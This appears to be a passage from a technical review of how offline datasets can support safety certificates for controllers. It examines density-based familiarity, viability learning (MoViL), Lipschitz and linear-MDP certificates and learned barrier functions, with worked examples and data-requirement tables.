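A density of 0.4 per metre is 0.004 per centimetre, so the same position passes a threshold of 0.05 when measured in metres and fails it when measured in centimetres. Kang and colleagues' percentage thresholds avoid this problem because changing the units multiplies every density by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

A nonlinear change of coordinates can also change how states rank by density. If y = g(x) is an invertible change of variable, the density of y is the density of x divided by |g'(x)|, so density falls wherever g stretches the space. Suppose a vehicle's speed v lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2v, so high speeds are the most common in the data. The logs could instead record kinetic energy, which is proportional to v², or the power needed to overcome air resistance, which is roughly proportional to v³.

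| Recorded variable | Density at v = 0.2 | Density at v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| v² | 1 | 1 |
| v³ | 3.33 | 0.83 |

All three logs contain the same information about the same journeys. But excluding the least dense 36% of the data rules out speeds below 0.6 in the first log and speeds above 0.8 in the third. In the second log, every speed is equally dense. The LDM theorem holds in all three cases, but the set it guarantees the vehicle can stay within is different in each.

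Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that for almost any ranking of the points, some invertible change of coordinates produces densities with that ranking, even if the density model is perfect. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a typical point and an unusual one while leaving the distribution the same. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives a simple example in which a change of variable turns a bell curve into a uniform distribution, so a search for low-density points finds nothing.

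Users rarely choose such awkward coordinates, but a neural network might learn them. The LDM in the crowd-navigation study and the density filter in the UNISafe experiments both measured density in features that a network had learned for another purpose.

Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing the data density by a second, background density. A change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. An LDM could use this ratio in place of P, and the proof of invariance would still hold, but the user would have to choose the background. In the vehicle example, a background uniform in speed reproduces the ranking of the first log, and one uniform in v³ reproduces the ranking of the third. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) warns that practical ways of generating the background often bring back the dependence on coordinates.

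A sensible background for a controller would give more weight to regions where the dynamics change quickly, because the model needs more data there. The ratio would then be low near the ball's ridge unless the recordings were especially dense there. Choosing such a background requires some prior knowledge of the dynamics, which the density alone cannot provide.

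## Which certificates a finite dataset can support

Proofs about learned sets need prior knowledge of the dynamics as well as data. The claim that a system can stay in a set concerns every state in that set, but in a continuous system, a finite dataset of transitions misses almost all of those states.

Recordings alone prove very little. If the dynamics are deterministic and a recording returns exactly to its starting state, the system can repeat that loop forever. If a recording stays safe for 50 steps, the system can stay safe for 50 steps from that recording's first state. Neither fact covers nearby states, however close. Certifying a whole set requires an assumption about the states between the recorded ones, and that assumption largely determines what a method can certify.

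### Enough recorded ways to continue

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that, throughout some set of states, the recorded behaviour stays in the set reasonably often. The exact version of its recursion starts from K₀, the states that are currently safe, and computes

K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k),

where Pre(K) contains the states from which some action leads into K with probability 1. The paper proves that these sets shrink to the viability kernel if K₀ is closed, the available actions form a closed and bounded set, and the dynamics are continuous. These conditions rule out the gap between "any finite number of steps" and "forever" that Bertsekas identified.

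A dataset can't show whether some action leads into K, because it contains only the actions that somebody tried. The learned version, MoViL, therefore estimates how often the recorded behaviour moves from s into the previous set without a safety violation. It keeps s if the estimate is at least the threshold p_min.

Theorem 2 of the paper gives conditions under which this works. The dynamics must be deterministic. There must be a set C of safe states such that, from each of them, the recorded behaviour stays in C at the next step with probability at least α. In every round and at every remaining state, the estimated probability may be at most ε₋ too low and ε₊ too high. If

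ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

then the learned set after k rounds contains all of C, and it contains only states from which the system really can stay safe for k steps.

With α = 0.10 and errors of up to 0.03 in each direction, any threshold above 0.03 and at most 0.07 is valid. With α = 0.05 and the same errors, the threshold would have to be above 0.03 and at most 0.02, so no valid threshold exists.

The lower limit on p_min excludes dead ends. If no action at a state leads into the previous set, the true probability is 0 and the estimate is at most ε₊, so the method removes the state. This part of the proof doesn't involve α, which matters only for keeping good states. With α = 0.05 and p_min = 0.04, every state the method keeps is still safe, but it may keep very few.

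The system s' = 2s + a shows how hard the condition on α can be to meet. Suppose states from −1 to 1 are acceptable, and the recorded actions at every state follow the earlier zero-centred bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.354. (The theorem needs a bounded action range, but cutting the curve off at ±3 changes nothing here.) At s = 1, only actions of −1 or below keep the system in the interval, and they have a probability of 0.0023. The theorem guarantees the whole interval only if ε₋ and ε₊ add up to less than that. But there is a 79% chance that none of 100 recorded actions taken near s = 1 is strong enough. For the smaller interval from −0.45 to 0.45, α is 0.10, and errors of 0.03 are tolerable.

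The theorem also fails when the dynamics are stochastic. If every action at a state has a 50% chance of taking the system out of the set, the estimate is 0.5. This is above a threshold of 0.1, so the method keeps the state even though no action can guarantee that the system stays in the set.

One test of the learned sets used a Dubins car avoiding a round obstacle, where the viable set can be computed almost exactly on a grid. After training on 200,000 transitions, MoViL wrongly accepted 0.42% of the states from which a collision was unavoidable and wrongly rejected 0.62% of the viable ones. An earlier method, FISOR, rejected 5.52% of the viable states but accepted no unsafe ones. FISOR was less accurate overall, but rejecting viable states does not make a certificate unsafe. Theorem 2 rules out wrongly accepted states, but only for the sets that the recursion defines. The test used the final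 network, which only approximates those sets.

MoViL also did well as a controller. Its average cost was within the limit on all 17 simulated tasks, eight with simple robots and nine with cars in traffic. In each group, the cost averaged 3–4% of the limit, the lowest of the seven methods compared. Its average rewards in the two groups were 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.52 and 0.42 for GSCO, which also had low costs in both. The paper's stated objective is zero cost, but the measured cost was above zero on 12 of the 17 tasks.

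Some of those violations may come from a part of the controller that the theorem doesn't cover. At each step, the controller proposes an action by imitating good recordings, and a separate network checks it. If the action fails the check, the controller takes whichever of ten candidates has the lowest predicted cost, whether or not that candidate passes.

### Starting from familiar states instead of safe ones

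K₀ can also be the set of familiar states. The recursion then searches for states from which the system can stay within the data, as the LDM backup does. The proof of Theorem 2 still holds, but with different inputs.

The dataset records whether each transition was safe, but familiarity must be estimated with a density model. The theorem assumes that K₀ is exact. If the density model wrongly counts a state as familiar, later rounds will not correct the error, because they check only where the state leads.

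If "familiar" means only that a state occurs in the dataset, every recorded transition ends in a familiar state, so every training label is positive. The recursion then has no examples of leaving the data and would keep the dead end E from the state-constrained example. A density threshold avoids this as long as some recordings pass from dense regions into sparse ones.

On the other hand, a useful α may be easier to find. The recorded behaviour produced the dense regions, so it probably stays in them fairly often, even if it is bad at avoiding collisions. Rare actions also contribute to α. If 100 different actions each have probability 0.001 and all lead back into the set, together they give α = 0.1. An LDM could reject all 100 because it scores each state-action pair separately.

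### Dynamics that vary slowly

A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the dynamics vary. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their outputs are at most Ld apart, so a single recorded transition also bounds the outputs for nearby inputs.

Suppose we don't know the formula s' = 2s + a, but we know that under any fixed action the distance between two states at most doubles. The dataset contains just two transitions. From 0.5, the action −1 led to 0, and from −0.5, the action +1 led to 0. Every state from 0 to 1 is within 0.5 of the first starting point, so the action −1 takes it to within 1 of zero. The action +1 does the same for states from −1 to 0. The two transitions and the bound therefore prove that the system can stay between −1 and 1 forever if it takes the action −1 from positive states and +1 from the rest.

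If the true constant were 2.2, the same policy could take the state from 1 to 1.1, outside the interval. Both cases could produce the same two recordings.

Jang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees*, built a full controller on this principle. Its aim is to bring a measured output close to zero and keep it there. It learns an inverse model from noise-free data, and at each step it aims for an output that occurs in the dataset. The certificate works as follows:

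1. Choose an accuracy δ, and build a set A₀ from balls around recorded next states, all with outputs within δ of zero.
2. For each recorded transition that ends in A₀, calculate how far from its starting state the system can be and still be certain to land in A₀. These distances give a ball around each starting state, and the balls together form A₁.
3. Check whether A₁ contains A₀. If it does, the controller can return the system to A₀ at every step, so the output stays within δ forever.
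4. Repeat the calculation in step 2 to find states from which the system reaches A₀ in two steps, three steps and so on.

Step 3 is an ordinary calculation on the dataset, which is rare for an infinite-horizon guarantee. But the ball sizes depend on Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the inverse model, and on a bound on the inverse model's complexity. Jang and colleagues assume the user knows all three.

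The paper's numerical example has three state dimensions, and its two Lipschitz constants are 6.5 and 0.22. With these constants, a system that starts a small distance ε from a recorded state is guaranteed to land within about 11ε of the recorded next state. To guarantee that it lands within 0.1, it has to start within 0.009.

This factor of 11 determines how much data the certificate needs. Let ρ be the radius of the largest ball inside A₀. Every ball in A₁ has a radius of at most about ρ/11, so by volume it takes at least 11³, or 1,331, of them to cover that one ball. The example has only 280 data points, so the check can't succeed at any accuracy from 0.1 to 0.5 that Jang and colleagues tried. Their other settings, from 1 to 3, would add nothing, because the example already limits the output to between −1 and 1. In the simulations, the controller brought the output near zero from all five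 starting points, which is much better than its dataset could certify.

The same volume argument gives a minimum number of transitions for any factor above 1.

| State dimensions | Factor 2 | Factor 5 | Factor 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 8 | 125 | 1,331 |
| 6 | 64 | 15,625 | 1.8 million |
| 12 | 4,096 | 244 million | 3.1 trillion |

Real requirements are higher, because balls can't fill a space without overlapping. The hopper in Kang and colleagues' experiments has 12 state dimensions, and its dataset of 8.5 million transitions is enough for a factor of 3.8 at most.

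When the factor is below 1, the system brings nearby states closer together, and much less data is needed. For example, with a factor of 0.5, a single transition that ends 0.1 from its starting point certifies the whole ball of radius 0.2 around that starting point. Lipschitz certificates are therefore most practical for systems that the recorded actions already stabilise.

In a second test, on an inverted pendulum, Jang and colleagues set the factor to 1.005, but the pendulum's equations imply a much larger one. The time step is a millisecond, and changing the angle noticeably in that time takes an enormous torque. The Lipschitz constant of the inverse model is therefore at least 90,000, and the paper's formula makes the factor at least as large as that constant. The controller performed about as well as a standard one, but without a guarantee.

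*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses smoothness in a way that can give a tighter error bound. It estimates a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the true and learned dynamics, which can be much smaller than the constant for the dynamics themselves. Suppose the dynamics have a constant of 6.5 and the model's error has a constant of 0.5. At a distance of 0.1 from a transition that the model predicts perfectly, its error is at most 0.05. Without the model, the next state could differ from the one in that transition by up to 0.65.

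Knuth and colleagues' planner stays in a domain where the model is reliable and feedback can keep the real system close to the plan. If the estimated constant is valid, the system stays safe, reaches the goal and remains near it. The feedback result requires at least as many controls as states, which excludes even the car on a straight road, since it has two states, position and speed, but only one control. Knuth and colleagues ensure that their estimate is valid with a chosen probability, but this guarantee depends on how the samples were drawn, and logs of normal operation are not random samples of a domain.

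### Known features and unknown probabilities

Random transitions need a different kind of assumption. Hashimoto and colleagues assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the probability of landing in any set A has the form

P(s' in A | s,a) = φ₁(s,a)ν₁(A) + … + φ_d(s,a)ν_d(A).

The features φ are known functions, and the weights ν are unknown. The expected value of any function of the next state is also a weighted sum of the d features, so the learner needs to estimate only d numbers for each function, even if there are infinitely many states.

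The method looks for a set of states from which some policy keeps the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. It works backwards from step N, at each stage estimating the probability of staying inside for the remaining steps and subtracting a margin that is larger where data are scarce. At a confidence level the user chooses, the resulting values underestimate the true probability at every stage, so the method accepts only states that qualify.

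This argument applies to a set chosen before seeing the data. A search that uses the data to choose the set will favour sets that look good by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore certify the result on fresh, independent data, and each of the N stages also needs its own independent data. They warn that splitting a single pool of experience afterwards isn't enough. An offline dataset could meet the requirement if it consists of independent recordings from a fixed policy and the user assigns whole recordings to each purpose.

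If the system is still in the set after N steps, the guarantee applies again for the next N, but the risk of leaving accumulates. If the chance of leaving within N = 10 steps is at most ε = 0.01, the guaranteed chance of staying for 1,000 steps is 37%.

The paper doesn't give a formula for the number of samples, but we can derive a rough figure when each feature marks one type of situation. After n visits to a situation, the margin is β/√(n+1). In the standard confidence bound, β is at least √d unless the user knows more about the weights. With d = 108 features, a margin of 0.05 then requires about 43,000 visits to each situation, or 4.7 million transitions in total. Over ten steps the margins add up, so keeping the same total means making each margin a tenth as large, which requires 100 times as much data at every stage. A sharper bound for this simple case would require less data.

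Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method with 108 features on mountain car, a standard problem where a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. Their set served as a safety filter during trial-and-error learning, so this was not an offline experiment. With the filter, the number of runs without a safety violation rose from 9 out of 30 to all 30 for both learning algorithms they tried. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 with the other.

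The filter clearly helped, but the theorem doesn't explain why, because mountain car doesn't satisfy its assumption. Mountain car's dynamics are deterministic, so a tiny change in the state can switch the probability of landing in a set from 0 to 1, and a weighted sum of smooth features can't change that abruptly. MoViL's theorem requires deterministic dynamics, so apart from trivial cases, no continuous system satisfies the assumptions of both theorems.

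The published grid is also too coarse for the theorem to certify any states. To cover states between grid points, the theorem subtracts an allowance for how much the features can change. The fastest-varying feature changes by up to 0.31 between a state and its nearest grid point, or 0.05 after scaling the features to the size that the theorem requires. Multiplying this by the 108 features gives an allowance of about 5.6, which is larger than any probability can be. The experiment instead used a confidence term tuned by hand.

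### A barrier that is exact only in theory

In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) learn a barrier function B(s) from recordings, using the discounted reachability recursion. A filter then combines B with a learned dynamics model to correct the controller's actions. They prove that the filter keeps the system in the safe set for the next step if B and its rate of change along the dynamics are exact. They add that fitting errors, limited data and model errors can break the guarantee in practice, and that the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate.

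V-OCBF also depends on how common safe actions are in the data, although its theorem doesn't include this condition. The recursion uses the maximum value over next actions. To avoid evaluating unrecorded actions, Tayal and colleagues replace that maximum with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. Suppose that 5% of the recorded actions at a state lead to safety, where B = 1, and the rest lead to failure, where B = −1. If values above the expectile get a weight of 0.9 and values below it get 0.1, the expectile is −0.36. The filter would classify the state as unsafe, even though a safe action exists. The expectile reaches zero only when 10% of the recorded actions are safe. MoViL's theorem has a similar requirement, but includes it explicitly as α.

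In simulation, 98.28% of episodes were free of collisions when a vehicle used V-OCBF to avoid an obstacle. The rate was 48.92% with the imitation policy alone, 92.87% with the same policy and an in-distribution barrier function, and 95.78% with FISOR. Giving V-OCBF's filter the true dynamics raised its collision-free rate to 99.52%, so errors in the dynamics model seem to explain most, but not all, of its failures.

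Known dynamics make a much stronger certificate possible. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) start with a simple controller that provably keeps the system within a small region around an equilibrium. They train a backup policy to bring the system into this region, then simulate it from the current state. If the simulated path stays safe and reaches the region in time, the state belongs to a control-invariant set. The backup policy needs no certificate of its own, because they check its behavior from each state by simulation. They report 100% safety on their tasks, including one with a ten-dimensional quadrotor.

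Recordings could partly replace the simulation. If a recording of a deterministic system enters a region where the system can provably stay, every earlier state in that recording has a path into the region. If that path is safe, the system can stay safe forever from that state. This result applies only to the recorded states, and someone still has to prove that the region is invariant.

### Checking the assumptions

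Most of these assumptions concern every state in some region, so a dataset can refute them but not confirm them. Suppose a user proposes a Lipschitz constant of 2. If two recordings with the same action start 0.1 apart and end 0.3 apart, the constant is too low. If the dataset contains no such pair, the constant may be correct, or the recordings may have missed the place where it fails. The complexity bound in Jang and colleagues' method has the same problem, because the fitted function is never more complex than the true one. They suggest multiplying the fitted function's complexity by a safety factor.

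Determinism is equally one-sided. Two different outcomes from the same state and action disprove it, but continuous data almost never contain an exact repeat.

MoViL's theorem requires an error bound at every state, but held-out recordings can only be used to measure an average error. As with the LDM error bounds, the average can be small even if the error is large at a few states. Conformal thresholds don't provide the required bound either, because they limit only false alarms on familiar recordings.

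| Method | What the dataset can establish | What the user must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| MoViL | how long each recording stayed safe, and the average error on held-out recordings | deterministic dynamics, and the values of α, ε₋ and ε₊ at every state |
| Jang and colleagues | whether A₁ contains A₀, once the constants are given | the Lipschitz constants, the complexity bound and the absence of noise |
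| Knuth and colleagues | an estimate of how fast the model's error varies | that the samples justify the estimate's stated probability |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | the margins, and whether the set passes on separate data | that the features are correct and the datasets are independent |
| V-OCBF | the average prediction error of the dynamics model | that the barrier and its rate of change are accurate wherever the system goes |

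Trust in a constant can be justified. An engineer who knows a vehicle's mass and the maximum force of its motor can calculate a limit on its acceleration without any recordings. Without such knowledge, the user can choose a more cautious constant, but in high dimensions this requires much more data. Doubling the factor from 2 to 4 in a 12-dimensional system raises the minimum number of transitions from 4,096 to almost 17 million.
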